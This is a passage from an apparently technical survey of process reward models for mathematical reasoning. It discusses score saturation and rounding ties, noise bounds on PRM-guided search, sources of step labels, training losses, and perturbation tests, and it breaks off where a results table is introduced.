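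Most edits to a wrong solution, however, leave it wrong, so a correctness checker is less sensitive overall than parity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random parameters will, for long enough inputs, have some input for which no single-symbol change alters the output. This doesn't by itself rule out an accurate checker, which also has such inputs, since a solution with two unrelated mistakes stays wrong after any one-symbol edit. The paper also reports that transformers learn a function called FIRST, which depends only on the first symbol, at practical input lengths, although the theory predicts that they shouldn't. These results give a reason to expect difficulty with flipped signs, but they don't show that a PRM can't detect them.

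Some training methods deliberately smooth the scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalises squared differences between the scores at neighbouring tokens of one response. This removes noise because most tokens carry little new information, but the paper acknowledges that it may reduce accuracy at tokens that carry more. The wrong plus in 3x + 6 is such a token. If the score should fall from 0.9 to 0.1 there, a single drop adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the penalty, while eight drops of 0.1 add only 0.08 in total. The method reduces this incentive to spread out the drop by letting the penalty change only the earlier score in each neighbouring pair. The penalty doesn't directly push the scores of two different candidates together.

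### Saturation, rounding and ties

Scores near 1 are often very close together because the sigmoid is almost flat there. A logit difference of 7 gives a score of 0.99909, and a difference of 8 gives 0.99966. This saturation shrinks the gaps between scores but does not change how the PRM ranks candidates, because a larger logit difference always gives a higher score.

Rounding can remove that order. Many systems run PRMs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. Between 0.5 and 1, it can store only multiples of 1/256, or about 0.004. The largest number it can store below 1 is 0.99609, and anything above 0.99805 rounds to 1. Any logit difference above about 6.24 therefore gives a score of exactly 1.0, so differences of 7 and 8 give the same score.

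Bfloat16 numbers are spaced much more closely near zero, so logit differences of −7 and −8 still give distinct scores, 0.0009 and 0.0003. Rounding therefore merges scores at the top of the scale, where a search makes most of its choices, but keeps low-scoring candidates in order. When two candidates tie, the choice between them may depend on something irrelevant, such as their position in a list. Ranking by the logit difference avoids most of these ties, because bfloat16 stores numbers between 4 and 8 at intervals of 1/32. So does converting the logits to a 32-bit format before computing the probabilities.

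Such ties occur in ordinary use. In the example on Qwen's model card for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model is loaded in bfloat16 and scores a four-step solution to a word problem about plastic flamingos. The printed scores are 1.0, 0.1904, 0.9766 and 1.0. The exact probability can't reach 1, so both scores of 1.0 come from rounding. The solution is wrong because its second step counts 18 pink flamingos instead of 12, which leads to an answer of 30 instead of 24. The PRM gives this step a low score but gives high scores to the two later steps that build on the mistake. Ranking by the last score would tie this solution with the best possible correct one, while ranking by the minimum score would place it near the bottom.

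Scoring a solution by its lowest step score can also produce ties. Suppose two solutions share a first step that scores 0.62, perhaps because it is badly worded. The second step scores 0.95 in one solution and 0.71 in the other, and the last step scores 0.97 in both. Both solutions receive a score of 0.62, even though their second-step scores differ by 0.24.

| Rule | Right solution (0.62, 0.95, 0.97) | Wrong solution (0.62, 0.71, 0.97) |
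|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Product | 0.571 | 0.427 |
| Mean | 0.847 | 0.767 |

The PRM's scores for the two second steps differ by 0.24, but this doesn't affect the minimum because neither is the lowest-scoring step. The tie is exact because a PRM that reads from left to right gives a shared prefix the same scores in both solutions. The minimum can separate the two branches only if a later step in at least one of them scores below the lowest score in the shared prefix.

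Averaging the step scores divides a gap at one step by the number of steps, so a gap of 0.24 becomes 0.08 over three steps and 0.012 over twenty. When two candidates share a prefix and differ only in the newest step, averaging shrinks the error in that step's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. But the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values doesn't shrink, so long solutions are more likely to tie if the system stores the mean in that format.

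Because the sigmoid saturates, the ranking of two solutions can also depend on whether their step scores are averaged as logits or as probabilities. Suppose one solution has two steps with logit differences of 8 and 1, and another has steps with 4 and 2. The first solution has the higher average logit difference, at 4.5 against 3. The second has the higher average probability, at 0.931 against 0.865, because the sigmoid compresses the 8 far more than the other values. Neither average is always the right one to use. Compression also affects Monte Carlo tree search and weighted voting, since both use the size of a score and not only its rank.

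### Several wrong candidates

A search usually compares more than two prefixes, and each additional wrong one is another chance for a scoring error to rank a wrong prefix first. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves lower bounds on how often this misleads a search. The paper calls a prefix viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every prefix, since the generator could correct a mistake such as 3x + 6 in a later step. The theorems are more useful if "non-viable" means that recovery is practically impossible.

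Their model of the PRM's score is

V̂(τ) = V(τ) + β(τ) + ε(τ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- τ is a prefix, V(τ) is its true value and V̂(τ) is the score that the PRM gives it.
- β(τ) is a systematic error, fixed for each prefix and limited in size.
- ε(τ) is random noise. Given the candidates, each prefix has its own independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
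- N* is the number of viable candidates and N⁻ is the number of non-viable ones.
- Γ is the largest gap in V + β between any viable candidate and any non-viable one.
- λ is any number we choose, and sets a cutoff used in the proof.

Theorem 1 concerns a greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring prefix at each step. If the candidates include at least one of each kind, then

P(the search keeps a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^N* · [ 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N⁻ ].

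The proof places a cutoff λ above the largest V + β among the viable prefixes. Each viable prefix scores below the cutoff with probability at least Φ(λ/σ), so by independence all N* of them do with probability at least Φ(λ/σ)^(N*). Before noise, a non-viable prefix scores at most Γ + λ below the cutoff, so its noisy score is above the cutoff with probability at least 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ). The bracket is the chance that this happens for at least one non-viable prefix. If it does and all the viable prefixes score below the cutoff, a non-viable prefix has the highest score. The inequality holds for every λ, so we choose the λ that gives the strongest bound.

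Consider two viable and six non-viable prefixes. If Γ = 0, the bound is p²(1 − p⁶), where p = Φ(λ/σ). Its maximum is about 0.47, at p = 0.79. If all eight prefixes have the same expected score, the exact risk is 6/8 = 0.75, because the search chooses at random. If Γ = σ, the bound falls to about 0.175. The exact risk is about 0.39 if every viable prefix has an expected score σ higher than every non-viable one. The theorem therefore guarantees some risk of failure, but its bound can be less than half the exact risk.

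The bound is looser when the candidates vary in quality, because Γ is the largest gap in the set. Suppose five of the six non-viable prefixes match the viable ones exactly, while the sixth lies three noise units lower. The true risk is about 5/7, or 0.71, but the bound drops to 0.004. Leaving out the sixth prefix raises the bound to 0.43, and this is valid because an extra wrong candidate can't make the search safer. We should therefore apply the theorem only to the close competitors when studying near-identical candidates.

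Beam search fails at a step only if non-viable prefixes fill every place in the beam. Joo and Klabjan extend the lower bound on risk to beam search by requiring at least as many non-viable prefixes above the cutoff as the beam has places. With two viable and six non-viable prefixes and no score gaps, widening the beam from one to two reduces the exact risk from 0.75 to 0.54 and the bound from 0.47 to 0.29.

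### When more candidates help

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use a similar model to argue that widening a beam eventually makes it worse. They assume one correct candidate among n, with an expected score Δ above the rest. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores exceeds their average by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives a largest useful pool of

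1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

candidates. This is between two and three when the gap is one noise unit, and about 16 when it is 2.33 noise units. The approximation is rough for small pools. For 15 wrong candidates it puts the highest score 2.33σ above the average, while the true figure is 1.74σ.

The threshold marks the point where the best wrong score overtakes the right one on average, not the point where searching becomes worse than taking a single sample. With a positive gap and independent noise of equal size, the right candidate is more likely to come top than any particular wrong one, so choosing the top score is better than choosing at random, however large the pool.

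The assumption of a single correct candidate also makes large pools look worse than they are, since extra samples usually bring some extra correct ones. Suppose each candidate is right with probability p, and right candidates have an expected score one noise unit higher. If the top score is x noise units above the average wrong score, the odds that it belongs to a right candidate are

( p / (1 − p) ) · e^(x − 1/2).

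Under these assumptions, adding candidates always improves the odds of selecting a correct one, because a larger pool tends to have a higher top score. Adding candidates does harm when systematic error, rather than noise, gives some wrong candidates a higher expected score than the correct ones, because a larger pool is more likely to contain such a wrong candidate.

The results of Dalal and colleagues fit this explanation at least as well as the one they gave. They ran beam search on questions from ten subjects, using three generators with seven or eight billion parameters each. They scored candidates with either a PRM or perplexity, which measures how confidently the generator predicts its own text. With the PRM, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, accuracy stayed level for Qwen and fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. Independent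 noise alone wouldn't push accuracy below that of a single sample, but a systematic preference for confident wrong text could. The drops could also be due to chance, since the standard errors at a beam width of four were 3.4 and 2.7 points.

On one biology question in the same paper, the search kept a path to the wrong answer with a score of −3.0405 and rejected a path to the right one with −3.0496, a margin of 0.009. The top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of the 2,770 biology selections. Dalal and colleagues call such selections nearly random, but the margins alone don't establish this, because the top two candidates may both be right or both be wrong. The margins are also differences in perplexity scores, so they are weak evidence about the margins of a PRM.

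### From one step to a whole search

Theorem 2 of Joo and Klabjan adds the generator. It assumes that the search has reached a viable prefix and samples N continuations independently, each of which stays viable with probability p. The chance that the greedy search leaves the viable prefixes at this step is then at least

δ(λ) = (1 − p)^N + Σₖ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k) · a^k · [ 1 − b^(N − k) ].

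The first term is the chance that the generator offers no viable continuation, in which case no scorer could help. The sum runs over k, the number of viable continuations, from 1 to N. C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N continuations, so the factors before a^k give the chance of having exactly k viable ones. The remaining factors are the bound from Theorem 1, with a = Φ(λ/σ) and b = Φ((Γ̄ + λ)/σ). Γ̄ is an upper limit on Γ for any set of continuations the generator might produce at this step.

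For example, suppose one continuation in four stays viable, eight are sampled, and Γ̄ equals one noise unit. The chance that none of the samples is viable is 10%, and the total risk is at least 27%. With 16 samples, these figures fall to 1% and 17%. The drop in the lower bound doesn't prove that the true risk falls, but the odds calculation above also suggests that it does when the gaps are equal. Joo and Klabjan stress the danger that more samples also bring more non-viable rivals.

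Corollary 3 follows the search through all its steps. If T is the number of steps and δₜ* is the strongest bound at step t, then

P(the prefix is still viable after T steps) ≤ E[ (1 − δ₁*) · (1 − δ₂*) · … · (1 − δ_T*) ],

where E is the average over the ways the search could go. A risk of at least 5% at every step gives a total risk of at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over ten steps. Over twenty steps it is 64%. Joo and Klabjan assume that errors stay the same or shrink with depth, because early steps are harder to judge. In their model, deep searches fail more often because they make more choices, not because later scores are noisier.

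The corollary holds only if the risk is 5% at every step of every search that is still on track, not just 5% on average. If half of all problems carry a 10% risk per step and the other half carry none, the average risk at the first step is 5%, but the total risk over ten steps is 33%. The corollary also assumes that a bad choice is final. If the generator sometimes corrects a flipped sign later, compounding the per-step risks overstates the chance that the search fails.

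### Independent noise and near-identical candidates

The theorems treat the noise in each score as independent. This is hard to accept for near-identical candidates, because we should expect the same PRM to make similar errors on both. Dalal and colleagues say that independence holds by construction because the system samples and scores each candidate separately. Separate sampling does make the draws independent before we look at the texts, but not once we know that two texts are almost the same.

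Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that systematic errors may be correlated across prefixes with similar meanings, and that their noise assumption isn't meant to describe every error. They then use a second noise model, in which part of the error changes smoothly with the PRM's internal vectors. Their remedy, a selection rule called maximin search, builds on that model by penalising beams of similar prefixes.

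When the errors of every pair of candidates have the same correlation r, the shared part of the error adds the same amount to every score and so can't change their order. The rest is independent noise with standard deviation s√(1 − r), and Theorem 1 applies with this value as σ. The table gives results for the three cases from the start of the section, along with the bound for two viable and six non-viable prefixes, with every gap equal to D.

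| Expected gap D | Correlation r | Chance of a wrong order in a pair | Least risk with two viable and six non-viable prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 24% | 17.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 41% | 37% |

Assuming independent errors would thus greatly exaggerate the risk in the second case. In the third case, assuming independence and keeping s = 0.1 would exaggerate it only slightly, because the gap is so small that the ranking is already nearly random.

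The effect is different when the wrong candidates resemble each other but not the right ones. Suppose the two viable prefixes share one scoring error, the six non-viable prefixes share another, and all eight have the same expected score. The prefixes in each group then get the same score, so the non-viable group ranks first half the time. The table compares the exact risk that a beam contains no viable prefix with the risk under independent errors.

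| Beam width | Independent errors | One shared error per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 50% |
| 3 | 36% | 50% |
| 4 | 21% | 50% |

A wider beam protects well against independent scoring errors, because several wrong prefixes would have to be scored too high at once. If the prefixes share an error, it raises all their scores together, and widening the beam from one to four makes no difference. So a correlation that helps the PRM rank a right candidate against a near-identical wrong one can also fill the beam with prefixes that contain the same mistake.

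Neither paper measures the correlation between a PRM's errors on similar candidates. Joo and Klabjan did test independent noise, adding normally distributed noise to each step score in a PRM-guided beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. It fell by a relative 12.7% (to about 62%) with a standard deviation of 1, and by a relative 16.9% (to about 59%) with a standard deviation of 3. Another passage gives the starting accuracy as 76%, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

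A rise of two problems in a hundred could easily be chance. Still, the search solved no fewer problems with noise of 0.1, which suggests that the smallest differences between this PRM's scores did little to help select correct solutions. The search ranked prefixes by their average step score, which also reduces the added noise. Over ten steps, a standard deviation of 0.1 per step becomes about 0.03.

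## What the training labels and the loss teach a scorer

A PRM learns to score steps from labelled examples. If two near-identical steps carry the same label, training does not push the PRM to score them differently, even when one is wrong. What the PRM learns about near-identical steps depends on where the labels come from and on how much the loss, the quantity that training reduces, rises when the PRM confuses them.

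### Three sources of labels

Step labels come from people, from a language model acting as a judge, or from Monte Carlo estimates. The annotators of PRM800K marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and a judge model can be prompted to do the same. Monte Carlo labels reflect only how often continuations from the step succeed. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) compares the three methods. People give very accurate labels but are slow and expensive. Judges need a lot of computation on large datasets and also make errors. Monte Carlo labelling works with open models but is often inefficient.

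Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the Monte Carlo procedure that many later PRMs follow:

1. Sample solutions to problems with known answers. They drew 15 per problem from each of two generators and removed duplicates.
2. Split each solution into steps.
3. After each step, have a language model called the completer write eight continuations.
4. Compare each continuation's final answer with the known one.
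5. Turn the results into a label. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does.

If the completer starts from the wrong expansion 3x + 6 = x + 8 and repairs it in five of eight continuations, the soft label is 0.625. The hard label is 1, the same as for the correct expansion.

This gave Wang, Li and colleagues about 440,000 labelled solutions without annotators. When the resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama generator, accuracy on MATH-500 was 44.5%, against 40.4% with an ORM and 39.4% with a majority vote. Their PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than from models like their own.

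Wang, Li and colleagues checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had annotated by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More continuations lowered the accuracy, probably because they gave wrong steps more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, whose problems are harder than GSM8K's easy ones. The two matched only 61.0 to 66.5% of the time across seven completers.

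### How much eight continuations can tell

Suppose two next steps from the same prefix, which we can call siblings, have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. With n continuations each, the standard error of the difference between their estimated rates is

√( (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n ) = √( 0.49 / n ).

For n = 8, the standard error of the difference between the two siblings' soft labels is 0.25, two and a half times the true gap of 0.1. The better sibling gets the higher label in 56% of cases, the two tie in 18%, and the worse one gets the higher label in 26%. The gap equals two standard errors only when n reaches 196.

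Training doesn't need every label to be accurate, because errors in soft labels average out over many examples. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of dividing a fixed sampling budget. With a small budget, covering more prefixes with fewer continuations each worked better, and more continuations per prefix helped only when the budget was large. But averaging helps with near-identical steps only if the training data contains many pairs with the same kind of difference. Some ways of choosing data make such pairs less likely. Han and colleagues built a comparison dataset using an earlier protocol that selects the solutions with the lowest cosine similarity, which would tend to leave out near-identical ones.

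Hard labels also have a problem that averaging can't remove. A step with success rate q gets the label "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. The table applies this formula to four pairs of siblings.

| Success rates of the siblings | Chance that each gets the label "correct" | Chance that their labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 57% and 83% | 45% |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 99.6% and 99.9% | 0.5% |
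| 0.05 and 0.95 | 34% and 100% | 66% |
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 99.9% and 100% | 0.1% |

The last row could represent the flipped sign when the completer usually corrects it. In almost every such pair, both steps are labeled "correct" in the training set. The third row is the same mistake with a completer that seldom recovers, yet the wrong step is still labeled correct a third of the time. Hard labels keep more of the difference on difficult problems, where success rates are low. In the first row, they widen the expected gap from 0.10 to 0.26.

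Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs got worse when a step needed more than one successful completion to be labelled correct, even though this rule would catch some mistakes that later steps repair. They tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and both selection and error detection deteriorated as the threshold rose, probably because success rates depend on the problem's difficulty as well as the step's correctness. If completions from a wrong step in an easy problem succeed 60% of the time, and those from a correct step in an olympiad problem succeed 20% of the time, no threshold labels both steps correctly.

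Wrong labels also interfere with learning from the right ones. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses this for PRMs that read images as well as text, assuming that errors flip each label with probability η. Even when the PRM already has the best possible parameters, each example still pushes them a little. The average squared size of this push is proportional to

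(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η,

where q here is the probability that the step's true label is "correct". Without label errors, clear-cut steps exert almost no push. At η = 0.25 the first term vanishes and clear-cut steps disturb the parameters as much as uncertain ones. The disagreement on PRM800K was higher still, at 33.5 to 39%, although those errors aren't random. The analysis singles out steps that got a positive label from very few successes. These behave like wrong steps with flipped labels, since the few successes often come from later self-correction.

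### The three sources compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of labels. They tested the PRMs on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

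| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, own data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best error detection from the smallest dataset. But only the middle two rows use the same solutions, so only they isolate the effect of the labels. PRM800K's advantage could also come from its problems or from the model that generated its solutions.

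Problem difficulty accounts for much of the difference between the middle two rows. Monte Carlo labels gave a higher F1 than the judge's labels on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but a much lower one on OlympiadBench (19.4 against 39.4). The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41% of them, down from 91% of the correct solutions on GSM8K. This drop is what we would expect if the PRM had learned to give low scores to steps in hard problems. Monte Carlo labels don't always have this effect. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data, which also uses Monte Carlo labels, accepted 94% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but found the error in only 7% of the wrong ones.

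Best-of-8 selection ranked the three sources in nearly the reverse order. All four results are within 1.6 points of each other and below the 66.2% of a simple majority vote. Zhang and colleagues point out that best-of-N gives credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, and one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%.

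Zhang and colleagues' remedy is consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, and on ProcessBench the PRM trained on them matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. Soft and hard labels did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests afterward. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and incorrect steps by giving many correct steps a target below 1.

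The released PRMs were trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered from three million. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge that had helped label its data. In best-of-8 it scored 67.6%, this time ahead of the majority vote.

Filtering has a drawback for near-identical steps that these averages don't show. When the completer often repairs a flipped sign, the Monte Carlo method labels the step "correct" but a good judge labels it "wrong", so the filter discards the solution. This keeps the PRM from learning a false label, but it also removes an example of the distinction the PRM has trouble making.

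*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* corrects such labels instead of discarding them. A judge model checks each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly revises the step being tested. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure for the tested step. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%. The method then retrains the PRM several times, and before each round it replaces any label that differs strongly from the PRM's score.

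| Labels, 128,000 solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| With the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| With corrections and relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The first row confirms that plain Monte Carlo labels give weak error detection. But selection improved along with detection here, so the reversed order that Zhang and colleagues found doesn't always hold. Their released PRM, trained on nearly twelve times as much data, still led on both tests, at 73.5% and 76.1%. The relabelling step could also do harm on close pairs. If the PRM already scores a line with a flipped sign as highly as the correct line, the method treats an accurate "wrong" label as noise and overwrites it.

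### What cross-entropy rewards

Most PRMs train with cross-entropy. For a step with label y and score r, the loss is

−[ y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r) ].

Each step contributes separately, so no term compares two candidates for the same problem.

Suppose a training set has two kinds of problem in equal numbers. The generator solves the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. A PRM that gives every candidate 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. A PRM that gives 0.9 to every candidate for an easy problem and 0.1 to every candidate for a hard one has a loss of

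−( 0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.1 ) = 0.325.

The loss has fallen by more than half, and the PRM now classifies 90% of candidates correctly. But it gives every candidate for a given problem the same score, so it can't help choose among them.

Telling apart siblings with slightly different success rates lowers the loss much less than recognising the problem's difficulty. If a pair has success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, predicting each rate instead of 0.55 for both lowers the expected loss by only 0.005, whereas recognising the problem's difficulty lowered it by 0.368. For a clean pair with labels 1 and 0, separating the two can remove the whole 0.693. Cross-entropy therefore rewards a PRM for catching flipped signs, provided that the labels are right and such pairs are common. If they make up one step in a hundred, separating them can lower the average loss by at most 0.007.

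The true probabilities minimise cross-entropy, so a PRM with enough data and capacity would also learn the differences between candidates for the same problem. With limited data, it can get most of the available reduction in loss from features that all of a problem's candidates share.

A scorer can also lower its loss without telling steps apart, because most step labels are positive. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. Giving every step a score of 0.731 instead of 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.582. Agrawal and colleagues blame this imbalance for the leniency of current PRMs. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones.

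Agrawal and colleagues show how this limits best-of-N when a scorer can only accept or reject. If a share p of the candidates is right and the scorer accepts every right one and a share α of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches

p / ( p + (1 − p)α )

as N grows. With p = 0.5, lowering α from 0.69 to 0.47 raises this limit from 59 to 68%. The limit exists because all accepted candidates tie, so the choice among them is random. A PRM with graded scores can do better, but only if its scores also rank the accepted candidates correctly.

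### Training on pairs from one prefix

Agrawal and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a loss on pairs of steps that continue the same prefix, one correct and one not:

−log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the correct and the wrong step. Anything that depends only on the problem or the prefix cancels in the subtraction. The PRM that knows only the difficulty of each problem would have a loss of 0.693 here, no better than guessing. The trained PRM still reads one candidate at a time, unlike a pairwise comparison model.

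PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased this to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. For example, the roots of a quadratic equation might appear before the simplification that leads to them. These examples teach a PRM to reject steps that come too early. They help less with detecting flipped signs, because the later step is often true and its text can differ greatly from the correct next step.

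The new training lowered the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. A uniform drop in scores could do the same without changing the order of any two steps, so the search results are better evidence about ranking. Accuracy rose by up to 22% in guided decoding and up to 33% in best-of-N. The full method changes the loss, the data and the order of training together, so these gains can't be credited to the loss alone.

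A simulation in the same paper isolates the effect of the loss by training two identical networks on the same pairs, one with cross-entropy and one with the pairwise loss. When the test pairs were sorted by the margin between the two items in each pair, the pairwise network still performed clearly better as the margin approached zero. This is direct evidence about pairs that are close in the sense of having a small margin, rather than similar text.

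Others build pairs from search trees. *MASPRM* (2025), a PRM for systems of cooperating agents, compares siblings by their estimated values. It uses a ranking loss because the search will use the PRM to rank siblings. *MedCoast* (2026) also builds pairs of siblings, for biomedical questions, and adjusts for near-ties. It scores each prefix by the share of correct endings below it and its distance from the nearest correct ending. If two siblings' scores differ by Δ, the loss uses a weight of σ(Δ). A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.525, barely more than the 0.5 for an exact tie.

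A loss that treats near-ties softly works well when both steps are valid. It works less well when one step has a flipped sign that the generator usually corrects later, because the wrong step then looks almost as good as the right one. Changing the loss also doesn't fix errors in the labels. If each step is labeled from eight continuations and the true success rates are 0.5 and 0.6, 31% of the pairs that don't tie would train the PRM to prefer the worse step.

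A pairwise loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 0.3 to the score of every continuation of one prefix leaves the loss unchanged. This shift doesn't affect the ranking when all the candidates are siblings, but a beam search also compares continuations of different prefixes, and the shift can change their ranking.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues address the comparison between prefixes. They score a step by its advantage, meaning the change it makes to the chance of success:

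A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the chance of success from prefix s and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. In their example, one step lowers the chance from a promising prefix by 0.05 and another raises the chance from a weaker prefix by 0.20. A beam ranked by Q can keep the first step and drop the second.

Subtracting V(s) does not change the gap between siblings, because they share the same V(s). If their values are 0.65 and 0.55, their advantages also differ by 0.10. The method can widen that gap only by using a second language model, the prover. It ranks steps by Q + αA, where Q is the original generator's value, A is the advantage computed from the prover's success rates, and α is the weight on the advantage.

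The prover can be the generator itself, given K attempts and a perfect answer checker. It then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, the same formula as for hard labels.

| Siblings' Q | Gap with K = 1 | Gap with K = 4 | Gap with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Giving the prover four attempts separates the siblings better in a hard problem and worse in an easier one. With 32 attempts, the prover succeeds from almost any starting point, so it can't distinguish the siblings. In beam search with a two-billion-parameter Gemma generator, four attempts worked best, ahead of 2 and 32. For the 27-billion-parameter generator, a weaker nine-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the generator itself.

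On MATH problems, beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM, though the two differ in search method as well as scorer. Beam search with the combined score also matched the accuracy of beam search with Q alone using about an eighth of the computation, and it found a correct solution more often. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to better exploration of different prefixes, but they didn't test near-identical candidates.

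### Conditional reward modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, aim for scores that mean the same thing in every solution. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that a solution first goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it was still on track before. The probability that it is on track after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t)),

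and the search ranks prefixes by S(t). For a solution with the right answer, the loss is −log S(T), where T is the last step. For a wrong one it is −log(1 − S(T)), plus a term that rewards placing the first error at the labelled step.

Siblings share every factor except the last, 1 − h(t), so their ranking depends only on h(t). Suppose S was 0.96 before the step. If the model gives h = 0.05 to the correct expansion and 0.90 to the one with a flipped sign, their scores are 0.91 and 0.10. If it gives them 0.05 and 0.06, the scores are 0.91 and 0.90. The formula preserves differences in the model's h values but can't add any. The labels come from Math-Shepherd's dataset and carry its Monte Carlo noise.

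The final-answer part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on S(T), so it can still reward a scorer for recognising hard problems. The error-location term works against this and proved essential. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a version without that term and used it to select solutions to MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128. With the term, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range.

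Their test of comparability pools the answers to different questions and checks whether the correct ones have the highest scores. A scorer that measured only the difficulty of each problem would do well on it. In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, 90% of the answers in its top half would be correct. A good result on this test is therefore not evidence that a scorer can separate two candidates for the same problem, whether or not they are similar.

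The researchers' beam searches come closer to comparing near-identical candidates, because with four candidates and a beam of one, the scorer chooses among four continuations of a single prefix at every step after the first. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in this setting for scorers they trained on the same data.

| Base model of the scorer | Ordinary PRM | Q-value ranking | Conditional model |
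|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.3 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.9 | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9 | 38.2 | 37.5 |

The conditional model ranked siblings better with both Qwen models and slightly worse with Llama, though the Llama differences are within the variation between runs. These siblings share a prefix, but Zhang, Shan and colleagues didn't measure how similar the competing steps were, so the gains could come from pairs that were easy to tell apart.

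## Experiments that change a solution and watch the score

Researchers can test a PRM by changing one thing in a solution and scoring it again. Because they made the change themselves, they know whether the score should move. The usual measure is

ΔR = R(changed solution) − R(original solution),

where R is the score of a whole solution. ΔR should stay near zero when they reword a step and fall sharply when they put an error into a correct solution. Near-identical candidates demand both at once. The invented scores in the algebra problem fail this test, because rewording the correct line lowered its score more than flipping its sign did.

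### Rewording, false assumptions and swapped questions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on the PRMs Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of change to ProcessBench solutions and check the results, and they inspected pairs by hand when the score moved by more than 0.5. They used Skywork's score for the last step, because that PRM estimates the chance of success, and Qwen's lowest step score, because that PRM looks for the first error. The table gives the average ΔR, with the standard deviation in brackets.

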